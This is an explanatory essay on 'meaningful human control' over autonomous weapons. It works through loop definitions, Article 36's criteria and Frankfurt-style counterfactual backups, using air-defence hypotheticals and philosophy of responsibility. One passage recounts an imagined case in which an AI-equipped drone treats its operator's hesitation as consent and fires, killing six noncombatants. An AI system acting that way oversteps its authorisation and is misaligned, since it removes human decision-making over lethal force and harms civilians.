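# Meaningful human control and counterfactual backup mechanisms in autonomous weapons

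## Autonomous weapons, human control and backups that act only on deviation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as quoted in Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*. Such a weapon need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. After a human switches it on, sensors and software control the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

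The law of armed conflict puts its duties on people. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Since 2013, much of the debate over how people can meet these duties when using autonomous weapons has used the term "meaningful human control", meaning the kind and degree of human control over the use of force that morality or law requires. A good deal of that control consists of powers that go unused on a given day. An operator may be able to stop an engagement but let it run, or a safety device may be in place but not triggered. It is not obvious whether these unused powers count towards control, or how they affect the operator's responsibility.

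### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are usually classified by the human's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

A human is in the loop, on Simpson's definition, when the system needs explicit human authorisation before it engages a target. The Reaper, a drone that British crews fly by remote control, is a plain case. The UK government told Parliament in 2012 that "all weapons employment depends upon commands from the flight crew", a statement reproduced in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). (Article 36 is a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons.)

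A human is on the loop when she monitors a system and can stop or change what it would otherwise do. The American Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that defends against incoming missiles, can work this way. Amoroso and Tamburrini list it with the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS as systems for which human supervision and a veto might be enough control, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*.

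A human who is out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is active. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155. A commander sets the search area shortly before launch. The munition then searches that area for a target signature, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. A tractor or a school bus might also match, and the commander would be unable to stop the strike.

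Unlike the Reaper, a supervised Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, because its supervisor may intervene but the gun can operate without her doing so. Government experts meeting in Geneva settled on a similar test in September 2026. Their wording, which Aurel Sari analyzes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), depends on what a system is *capable* of doing without its human operator, regardless of what the operator actually does.

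### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 wrote *Killer Robots* in April 2013 as a commentary on British policy. A few weeks earlier, a minister had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. The Ministry of Defence had been less categorical in a 2011 doctrine note. It wrote that only a small technical step would separate a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor from one that fires based on its own sensors, and that such firing would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

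Article 36 replied that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all, so "human control" without further elaboration rules out very little. It asked instead for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and named three requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why the system has proposed a given object as a target, of the aims of the mission and of the weapon's likely effects.
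- **Action:** starting the attack should require a positive action by a human operator.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

A person can be in the loop by any definition and still control very little. In a November 2013 memorandum, Article 36 imagined a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else.

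That example became one of two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later and fuller account that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 as a briefing paper for a UN meeting in April 2016. The first premise is that people broadly regard a machine that applies force without any human control as unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses "fire" at a computer's prompting, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. These premises rule out two extremes but do not fix a point between them, and Roff and Moyes write that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a collective definition. They list elements that strengthen control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a potential for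 timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. But Article 36 (2016) concedes that such elements do not immediately establish how much control is sufficient.

The phrase spread anyway, probably in part because of this openness. Article 36 claims to have coined it. Amoroso and Tamburrini found an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare, but credit the organisation with making the idea central to the debate. They give three reasons for its success. Diplomats without technical training understand it at once. Its "constructive ambiguity" lets governments with different aims talk to each other. It also replaces the difficult problem of defining where automation ends and autonomy begins with a question negotiators can at least bargain over, which is how much human control a weapon ought to have.

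Because "meaningful human control" is ambiguous, people who use the phrase may want different things. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the phrase soon circulated without its ending, "over individual attacks". Some readers then took it to mean control over the weapon system, and others control over the system's critical functions. The Dutch government held that humans exercise control when they plan an operation, before they deploy the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this helps little when the weapon pursues targets that appear later.

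Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that requiring a positive human action for every attack amounts to control, but objects that it sacrifices the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. She also notes that supervision, by definition, falls short of positive action, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to accept a veto as meaningful control under the 2013 criteria.

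Diplomacy has not closed the gap. The experts' report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Turkey stated for the record, in a United Nations transcript of the talks, that it reads such references as creating no new legal standard. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

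### What the control is for

Amoroso and Tamburrini make more progress by taking three standard objections to autonomous weapons and deriving from each a function that human control must perform.

The first objection is that autonomous weapons would break the law. Machine learning systems sometimes make bizarre errors that a human would easily spot, and a battlefield changes in ways nobody tested for. So a human must act as a fail-safe, preventing unlawful harm when the weapon makes a mistake.

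The second objection is that there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness in a particular person, but the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each plead a limited role or an unforeseeable malfunction. To meet this objection, human control has to keep somebody accountable for what the weapon does.

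The third objection rests on human dignity. On this view, only a moral agent should make decisions that affect someone's life, body or property in war, and a machine is not a moral agent. Unlike the other two objections, this one would apply even if the weapon never made a mistake.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that how much control these functions require depends on the weapon and its use. They distinguish five levels. At the first, a human selects the target and initiates the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can veto. At the fifth, the program does everything after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default and rule out the fifth. They allow the third for targets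 that humans have already chosen in planning, and in structured settings where a human confirms that no civilians are present. They regard the fourth as possibly acceptable for defending sites or vehicles with people in them. Air defence is therefore about the strongest case for control by veto, and doubts that arise there will be at least as serious in other uses.

### Backups on either side of the human

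A counterfactual backup is a mechanism, or a person, that stays inactive unless events deviate from a set course and then takes over. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is an example. If the pupil stops at a red light, the instructor does nothing, and the pupil has done the braking. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such a backup in 1969 to argue that a person can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided.

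A weapon's backup can be a machine or a human. In the first case, the operator decides, and software takes over if her decision departs from what its designers intended. In the second, software runs the engagement, and the operator takes over if it goes wrong. Roff and Moyes leave room for both when they write that very fast systems should allow timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human". Which of these intervenes may not matter much if the backup is only a fail-safe, but it matters a good deal if the point of the control is that a moral agent decides.

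Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute opens with an imagined case of the first arrangement. An AI-equipped Reaper drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. A human was nominally authorising strikes, but the drone treated her silence as sufficient. Because the machine backing up the human took over in this case, its contribution is fairly clear. It is harder to say what a backup contributes when it does not take over.

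### One battery, four versions

In a hypothetical case that holds everything fixed except the backup, an air-defence battery protects an occupied base. Two tracks appear on the operator's screen, and the software classifies one as an incoming missile and the other as an airliner on a scheduled route. The battery launches one interceptor, which destroys the missile, and the airliner flies on.

In the first two versions the operator is, as far as she can tell, in the loop and must press a button to fire. In the other two she appears to be on the loop, where the battery counts down and fires unless she presses "abort".

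| Version | What actually happens | What would have happened on deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing backup | The operator judges the missile hostile and fires at it. | Had she decided not to fire, software would have launched the interceptor anyway. |
| Blocking backup | The operator fires at the missile and leaves the airliner alone. | Had she decided to fire at the airliner, software would have held the interceptor back. |
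| Working veto | The battery selects the missile and counts down. The operator watches, agrees and lets it fire. | Had she pressed "abort", the interceptor would have stayed in its launcher. |
| Failed veto | The same: the battery counts down, and the operator agrees and lets it fire. | Had she pressed "abort", the interceptor would have launched all the same, because the command link is dead. |

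Neither the backup nor the veto is used in any of the four versions. In the first two, the operator does not know about the backup software, and in the fourth she believes that her button works. These stipulations prevent the backup from affecting her reasoning. An operator who knew of a forcing backup might see no point in refusing, and one who knew of a blocking backup might check the second track less carefully. The backup would then influence events through her expectations, so it would no longer be true that it did nothing.

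The forcing and blocking backups each take an option away from the operator. The forcing backup removes her power to hold fire, which a human fail-safe needs when the software has misread a track. The blocking backup removes only her power to shoot at something she should never shoot at, and she can still choose not to fire at the missile. If losing any option reduces control, both backups reduce it. Many people will want to say that only the forcing backup does, but they then need to explain why some options matter more than others.

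A camera in the control room would record the same events whether the veto worked or not. Yet by the definitions above, the operator with the dead link is out of the loop, because she can neither approve the engagement nor stop it, and she has no way of knowing this. The forcing backup has a similar effect on the first operator. Her battery does not need her authorisation, so on a literal reading of the Geneva wording it is an autonomous weapon even on a day when she weighs the evidence and presses the button. The result is the same under Article 36's 2013 criterion, under which an attack must *require* a positive human action, since this attack only included one. By these standards, control depends on what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

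Other considerations suggest that what actually happened matters. If the purpose of control is that a moral agent decides on the use of force, the operator with the forcing backup seems to have served it well, and arguably better than the operator with the working veto, who let a program's choice go through. It is harder to say who is accountable. Suppose the "missile" was really an aircraft full of evacuees, and both the software and the operator misread it in all four versions. An inquiry would find that two operators fired and two did not, that only one of the two who did not fire could have prevented the deaths, and that no backup ever acted. It is unclear whether a backup that never acts can change who is in control.

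## Frankfurt's argument that responsibility does not need alternatives

For more than fifty years, philosophers have debated the related question of whether a backup that never acts can change who is *responsible*. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it cannot. He rejected the principle of alternative possibilities, under which a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In this debate, a person is morally responsible for an act if, roughly, it would be appropriate to praise, blame, thank or resent them for it.

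The principle fits many ordinary judgments about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. Most people would blame Kurt, but not if they learned that a bully had forced him to do it or that a neurological disorder had compelled him. Defenders usually add a clause about earlier choices, which extends the principle to cases such as a man who becomes violent when drunk. He may be unable to stop himself from throwing a punch, but he is still to blame if he chose to drink.

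### Jones and Black

Frankfurt suspected that ordinary excuses fail to separate two facts. The bully leaves Kurt no alternative and is also the reason Kurt takes the lunch. Finding out which fact excuses him requires a case in which something removes the alternatives without causing the act.

Frankfurt's first examples involve threats. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible. But if he acts for his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do it. A critic can reply that Jones had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

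Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man, Black, who intervenes only if he has to. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make sure that Jones both decides on and performs the act Black wants. Jones decides on that act for his own reasons and carries it out, so Black never intervenes.

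Frankfurt lets the reader choose how Black would force Jones to act. Anyone who thinks a threat would leave Jones an alternative can imagine a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his nerves. In a footnote, Frankfurt also lets readers replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same job, or with natural forces that involve no will. A forcing backup in a weapon has this structure, at least in theory.

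### The argument premise by premise

Frankfurt did not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. If Black did not exist, Jones would be responsible for what he does.
2. With Black standing by, Jones cannot avoid deciding on the act and performing it.
3. Black's readiness plays no part in bringing the act about. Without him, Jones would do the same thing for the same reasons.
4. A fact that plays no part in explaining why a person acted has no bearing on whether he is responsible for the act.
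5. So Jones is as responsible with Black standing by as without him, even though he could not have done otherwise, and the principle is false.

Frankfurt's story is meant to include the assumptions that Jones would be responsible without Black and that Black contributes nothing. Critics mostly dispute either that Black removes every alternative or that a fact can matter to responsibility only by explaining the act.

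Frankfurt supports premise 4 by arguing that people accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse because they take it to explain why the person acted. Someone who offers this excuse while knowing that he acted for different reasons is being disingenuous. Frankfurt would therefore replace the principle with a narrower one, which excuses Kurt but not Jones: a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

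David Widerker, who defends the principle that responsibility requires alternatives, replies that anyone who blames Jones must be able to say what he should have done instead. If Black would have blocked every other course, there seems to be no good answer. A supporter of Frankfurt can reply that we blame Jones for what he did and for his reasons, which would have been just as bad if Black had not existed. But this is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks we can blame a person only if we could reasonably have expected them to act differently.

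The dispute matters to philosophers largely because of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and removes all alternatives, and responsibility needs alternatives, then nobody is responsible for anything. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, can use Frankfurt's argument to deny that responsibility needs alternatives. But *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, which defends compatibilism, calls it a bad argument that should not change the mind of anyone who already believes responsibility needs alternatives.

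### Guidance control and regulative control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book gives the best-known account of what makes Jones responsible if alternatives do not. They illustrate it with Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. Sally steers to the right, and her instructor is happy to let her, so he never needs to act. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and made the car go right, just as it actually does.

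Sally has what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, because she steers the car to the right herself, but she lacks regulative control, because she could not make it go anywhere else. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, gets the same result without an instructor. He imagines driving a car with a hidden fault that would send it right if he tried to turn left. He turns right, and the steering works normally. He guides the car to the right, rather than merely causing it to go right as he might by sneezing or having a seizure. Fischer concludes that guidance control is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires, although responsibility also has a separate condition about what the agent knows.

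Guidance control has two conditions. One is moderate reasons-responsiveness, which requires the mechanism that produces the act to be suitably sensitive to reasons, including moral ones. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way the act comes about. He separates recognising reasons from reacting to them, and sets a stricter requirement for recognition. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand. She is reactive enough if, in at least one possible scenario, the same mechanism would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

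Article 36's imagined operator, who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, would presumably fail this condition. He could leave the button alone, so he has an alternative. But if he presses it out of fixed habit, that habit does not respond to anything about the target.

The other condition is that the mechanism must be the agent's own. If somebody secretly implanted in a person's brain a way of reasoning that responds to reasons perfectly well, Fischer does not think this would make the victim responsible. On his view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves having certain beliefs about their own agency and its effects. Many philosophers reject this subjective element, and Fischer says he could drop it without giving up his main claims.

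Fischer counts Sally's steering as responsive to reasons, even though she could not have made the car go left. He holds fixed the mechanism that actually operated, Sally's ordinary practical reasoning, and considers what it would have led her to do if the reasons had been different. If a child had run into the road on the right, she would have tried to steer left. The instructor, who in this story insists on going right whatever happens, would then have taken over and sent the car towards the child, but that takeover would have been a different mechanism. Including it would test how the instructor responds to reasons, which has no bearing on how Sally came to steer right. Similarly, a glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, because it would break if something struck it without the packing.

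Critics of Frankfurt can also use this comparison. If the wrapped glass is still fragile, then Jones, whose brain Black has not touched, still has a general ability to decide otherwise, much as a healthy driver stranded in the wilderness still knows how to drive. Some philosophers conclude that the principle was always about general abilities and that Frankfurt never refuted it. Neil Levy asks a further question, whether devices outside a person can also be part of her capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a doubt about whether this general ability is the one people traditionally had in mind. A general ability to hold fire would also do little to protect an aircraft's passengers if a forcing backup would launch the interceptor anyway.

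### Whether some alternative always remains

Black stays idle because Jones shows no inclination to do otherwise, but Jones could at least have shown one. Fischer calls such remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom", and several philosophers argue that Jones is responsible because he has them.

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, discusses an example from Keith Wyma. When Wyma was four, he rode a bicycle without training wheels for the first time while his father ran alongside, arms around him but not holding him up. The boy could not have fallen. Wyma thinks the triumph was still his, because he could have faltered enough for his father to steady him. Likewise, Jones could have failed to do the act *on his own*, and then he would not have been responsible for it.

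Fischer replies that if responsibility depends on alternatives, they must be robust, meaning that they at least involve something the agent does voluntarily. Jones's only alternative was to show a different brain pattern, which he would not have chosen, and Black would then have taken over. Suppose that Jones would not be responsible if he had no alternatives at all. Fischer cannot see how adding a path on which Jones becomes a puppet would make him responsible, and compares the idea to alchemy. Robert Kane, who thinks that responsibility requires alternatives, agrees that they must be voluntary. Fischer thinks the bicycle ride was Wyma's because of how he pedalled and balanced.

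Some philosophers answer that a flicker need not be anything Jones does, so long as it indicates that nothing determined his decision. Others say that if Black takes over, Jones has still refrained from deciding on his own, and that this is a way of doing otherwise. Fischer admits that his case is not decisive. His reply looks strong when the only alternative is an involuntary twitch, but much weaker when the intervener reacts to something the agent does on purpose.

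### The dilemma about the prior sign

A harder objection starts with how Black knows when to intervene. Frankfurt says that Black is an excellent judge of such things, and suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. Later versions of the case usually include such a sign. Jones first shows the sign, then decides, then acts.

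Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet, among others, ask whether the sign guarantees the decision.

- If it does, something settled Jones's decision before he made it. Anybody who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible, and it would beg the question to insist that he is.
- If it does not, Jones could show the sign that keeps Black idle and then decide the other way. He has a robust alternative after all.

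Either way, the example fails to show a person who is clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) accepts a sign that guarantees the decision. Jones raises his left eyebrow if he is about to choose the Democrat and his right if he is about to choose the Republican. Determinism holds, so when the left eyebrow goes up, Black does not need to intervene. Fischer at first concludes only that *if* Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. He then argues separately that determinism does not undermine responsibility in any other way. The weak point is that, by Fischer's own account, Black removes Jones's alternatives only in combination with determinism, and determinism, unlike Black, plays a part in what Jones actually does.

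Others have looked for cases in which nothing guarantees the decision. Derk Pereboom describes Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Only a strong moral reason could change Joe's mind, and even that might not. A device in his brain would make him choose to evade taxes if it detected such a reason occurring to him with enough force. No such reason occurs to him, and he decides to cheat without the device intervening. To decide otherwise, he would first have had to think of the moral reason, which would have triggered the device. Yet his decision is never settled in advance, because the reason could have occurred to him at any moment. Critics, including Ginet and Widerker, are not satisfied. Much seems to depend on whether Joe could have deliberately called the moral reason to mind, since that would be a voluntary alternative.

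Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a case in which Black does not rely on a sign of what Jones will decide. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set time unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that time. He does, so the process never produces anything. David Hunt imagines instead that something has blocked all the neural pathways to other decisions, and that Jones happens never to need them. A common worry is that if every other pathway is closed, the blockage itself determines what Jones will decide. Carlos Moya adds that a man in this condition would make the same decision however good the reasons against it, so his decision-making does not respond to reasons in the way that guidance control requires. Moya's objection is serious for anyone who wants to rely on both Mele and Robb's case and Fischer's account of control, because an intervener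 can be left out of Fischer's test only if it is outside the mechanism being tested.

Fischer concedes that nobody has produced an example in which the agent has no alternative at all and still seems responsible. He rests his case on a combination of intuitions, a general principle that explains them, and an account of why people were attracted to the principle that responsibility requires alternatives. The claim that the mere presence of an unused backup device does not excuse anyone has held up better than the claim that Frankfurt's examples refute the principle outright.

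### What a real backup would detect

A philosopher can stipulate that Black's device detects the right brain pattern, but a weapon's designer has to choose something a sensor can detect, such as signs of an intention, a button press or a lapse of time. Each of these corresponds to a different stage of the operator's decision.

To detect an intention, software would have to infer it from outward signs such as the operator's gaze or hand movements. These signs come closest to Frankfurt's twitch, and relying on them raises the same dilemma. Suppose a forcing backup catches 95 out of every 100 decisions to hold fire before the operator has completed them. In the other five cases she holds fire and the interceptor is not launched, so she still has an alternative, although she cannot know when it is open to her. The designer could improve the catch rate by waiting for later and clearer signs, which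 leave her less room to change her mind, but by then she would have done more of her deciding and might already have finished.

A button press is far easier to detect, but it comes after the decision. If pressing a "hold" button would make the software launch the interceptor anyway, an operator who presses it has already decided not to fire and acted on that decision. Black would have prevented her from making the decision, whereas this software only stops it from taking effect.

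John Locke's older example of a man in a locked room has the same feature. The man stays gladly, not knowing about the lock. He could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. Critics say he is responsible for deciding to stay, because he could have decided otherwise, but not clearly responsible for staying. An operator whose backup mechanism responds to button presses is in the same position. She could have decided to hold fire, even though the launch was unavoidable. The software does not need a prior sign of her decision, so the dilemma about prior signs does not arise, but her decision to fire is also not a counterexample to the principle that responsibility requires alternatives.

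A lapse of time is an even cruder sign of what the operator has decided. If her only button is the one that fires, a decision not to fire looks the same to the software as hesitating or fainting. The software can only set a deadline and treat silence as deviation, as the drone did in Trabucco's imagined case. When the deadline passes, the software may override a firm decision not to fire, or it may intervene while the operator is still checking the track and prevent her from reaching a decision.

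Blocking backups have an easier task, because firing at the airliner requires a command. The software can check the target against those its designers excluded and withhold the interceptor. By then the operator has decided to shoot down an airliner and tried to do so, and she would have to answer for the attempt. But if every command has to pass through the software, it also plays a causal role when the operator correctly fires at the missile, because it releases the interceptor. Frankfurt's argument covers only interveners that could be removed without changing what happened or why. A backup that only monitors commands unless it needs to block one can meet this condition, but software that must approve every launch may not.

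The easiest triggers to build would respond to what the operator does, or fails to do, after she has had some chance to decide. They would make the outcome unavoidable but leave the decision largely to her.

### What the argument would establish

If Frankfurt's argument is sound, at least one possible person is responsible for an act he could not have avoided. One case is enough to refute the principle, because the principle covers every case. The argument does not show that people without alternatives are generally responsible, so Kurt still has his excuse. Fischer (1982) pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* that it also does not show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Determinism might undermine responsibility in some way unrelated to alternatives.

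Frankfurt's conclusion concerns acts, including decisions. For consequences, Peter van Inwagen proposed that a person is responsible for a result of what she did only if she could have prevented it. This principle is harder to refute with Frankfurt's method. Jones may be responsible for voting Republican, but it is less clear that he is responsible for the Republican having one more vote, since that would have happened whatever he decided.

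William Rowe argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented. In his example, you throw a switch that sends a train down a track where somebody has tied up a dog. Unknown to you, someone else would have thrown the switch if you had not. Rowe holds you responsible for the dog's death, although it would have happened anyway. The question is unsettled, and it matters for weapons because investigators will usually ask who is responsible for the deaths as well as for the decision. Failures to act raise separate difficulties. An operator who lets a battery fire is less like Jones, who acts in Frankfurt's original example, than like the driver in a later one, who is content to let his car coast downhill.

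The word "control" does not settle whether any of this applies to control over a weapon. In 1982 Fischer took Frankfurt's argument to mean that a person could be responsible without having control. He later described such a person as having a kind of control, and reserved "control over" for the regulative kind. By that usage, Article 36's demand for control "over individual attacks" is a demand for the power that Jones lacks, though Article 36 presumably did not have Fischer's distinction in mind.

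Fischer's account of why guidance control is worth having gives a more substantial reason for caution. He compares it to the work of a sculptor who makes a piece that a friend would otherwise have made in exactly the same form. The sculptor makes no difference to what the world contains, but he expresses himself, and Fischer thinks morally responsible action has a similar value. A human fail-safe, however, has to make a difference to what happens, whereas keeping somebody accountable, or leaving decisions about life and death to a moral agent, might require only that the operator guide the attack for reasons of her own. Two people could therefore accept Frankfurt's argument in full, hold the operator with the forcing backup responsible for her decision to fire, and still disagree about whether she had meaningful control.

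## When a machine would override the operator

The argument that the operator with the forcing backup lacked control is short:

1. An operator controls an attack only if it would not have happened had she decided against it.
2. With a forcing backup in place, the attack would have happened anyway.
3. So she does not control the attack, even on a day when the backup never acts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks she did control the attack has to reject one of them.

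### Whether control has to make a difference

Whether the attack would have happened anyway depends partly on what counts as the same attack. In the air-defence example, the software would have launched the same interceptor at the same missile if the operator had refused. If an attack is just this interceptor destroying that missile, it would have happened either way. If an attack includes the decision behind it, the software's attack would have replaced the operator's. This finer description makes it too easy to claim that the operator had control. The people attacked could not tell the two attacks apart, and a human fail-safe who can only choose between them cannot prevent an attack.

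The premise that control has to make a difference is easier to doubt. Suppose two officers share a console, and each has the authority to fire. One launches an interceptor, and her colleague would have launched the same one if she had not. By premise 1, she did not control the attack. Her colleague did nothing, so it seems that nobody controlled it, which is hard to believe when two competent people were watching and both wanted it to happen.

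A defender of the premise can reply that the officers controlled the attack together, because it would not have happened if both had decided against it. This seems right, and it suggests a better version of the premise: *humans* control an attack only if it would not have happened had the relevant humans decided against it. The forcing backup does worse than the colleague by this standard, because nobody at the console can prevent the launch. But the relevant humans may also include whoever designed the backup and whoever chose to install it.

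Followers of Frankfurt would reject even the improved premise, because guidance control does not require the power to change the outcome. The best-known theory of meaningful human control builds on guidance control but adds counterfactual conditions.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for guidance control: the mechanism behind an act must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza were mostly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, citing work in the philosophy of mind that treats tools as parts of human thinking. They call their versions of the two conditions tracking (responsiveness to reasons) and tracing (ownership).

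Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers used to define knowledge as true, justified belief, but a justified belief can be true by luck. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, somebody watches Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final on television, leaves to make coffee, comes back to see Federer win, and switches off. Unknown to the viewer, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins the real match, so the viewer's belief that he won is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

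Nozick's definition excludes such cases. A person S knows a proposition P if:

- P is true.
- S believes P.
- If P were not true, S would not believe it.
- If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition, because he would have believed that Federer had won even if Federer had lost. The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in other circumstances. With the "if" of elementary logic, the third condition, "if P is false, S does not believe P", would be true whenever P is true, so it would add nothing to the first condition.

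Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon to track two things in this sense. It must track the relevant facts, so that it would register children at the target if they were there and not otherwise. It must also track the moral reasons of the relevant humans, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Getting the right result in a given case is not enough. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system that relies on probabilities can still track, as long as it responds reliably enough for its purpose.

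Tracing extends the idea that a drunk driver answers for a crash she could no longer prevent, because she chose to drink. With a complex weapon, someone else may have made the earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements.

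The two conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but they do not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage satisfies both, because the weapon serves his bad reasons and he is clearly to blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an automatic system that a human can overrule, though they do not discuss forcing backups. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from each other. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but can override it if, for example, the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot has a duty to check in advance, or have others check, whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult.

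A hidden forcing backup, which would make the battery fire even if the operator refused, makes it impossible to trace the battery's action to her. She cannot find out that her refusal would have no effect, so she does not understand what the battery can do, and tracing has to lead to whoever installed the backup. Telling her about the backup would remove this objection, although, as noted earlier, it might then influence her decision.

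### What has to respond to reasons

Even if tracing succeeds, tracking gives different results for the same launch depending on whether it is applied to the operator or to the whole battery. The operator's thinking responds to reasons, since she would have held fire if the track on her screen had looked like an airliner. But the battery as a whole, including the backup, does not respond to her reasons, because once the software has classified a track as a missile, the battery will launch whether she agrees or not.

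Fischer would test only the operator's thinking, since the backup is a different mechanism and never ran. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would find it harder to exclude the backup, because they already count the equipment as part of the mechanism. Their text gives some support to both excluding and including it. They apply tracking to the system "actually used", and nobody used the backup. But they also want the weapon to respond to human reasons however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect, which seems to apply to everything that could cause a launch.

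Nozick's theory doesn't settle the matter, because the same problem arises for knowledge. Suppose a commander checks a target through a working camera and sees correctly that no children are there, but an enemy stands ready to replace the picture with an old recording if any appear. The commander's belief tracks the facts if the method is the camera as it actually worked, but not if the method includes everything that could affect the picture. Nozick's conditionals are therefore true or false only once somebody has decided what to hold fixed.

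Fischer and Ravizza make a related distinction when they turn from acts to consequences. *Killing and letting die* explains that, on their view, a death is attributable to a person only if her conduct came from her own reasons-responsive mechanism and the world then responded to that conduct in a stable, non-deviant way. The operator's conduct meets the first condition, and the interceptor she launched reached the missile by the normal route. It remains unclear whether that route includes an idle circuit that would have produced the same launch.

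Whether to test the operator alone or the whole battery should probably depend on the purpose of the test. An investigator judging the operator after a launch knows which mechanism produced it, and so has good reason to examine her thinking and ignore a backup circuit that never ran. Someone certifying the battery beforehand cannot know whether the next launch will come from the operator or the backup, so he has to test both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend their conditions as design requirements and want responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so their theory probably requires testing the whole battery. Tested as a whole, the battery does not track the operator's reasons.

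### Whose reasons the backup carries

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers, programmers or legislators. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society has set, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

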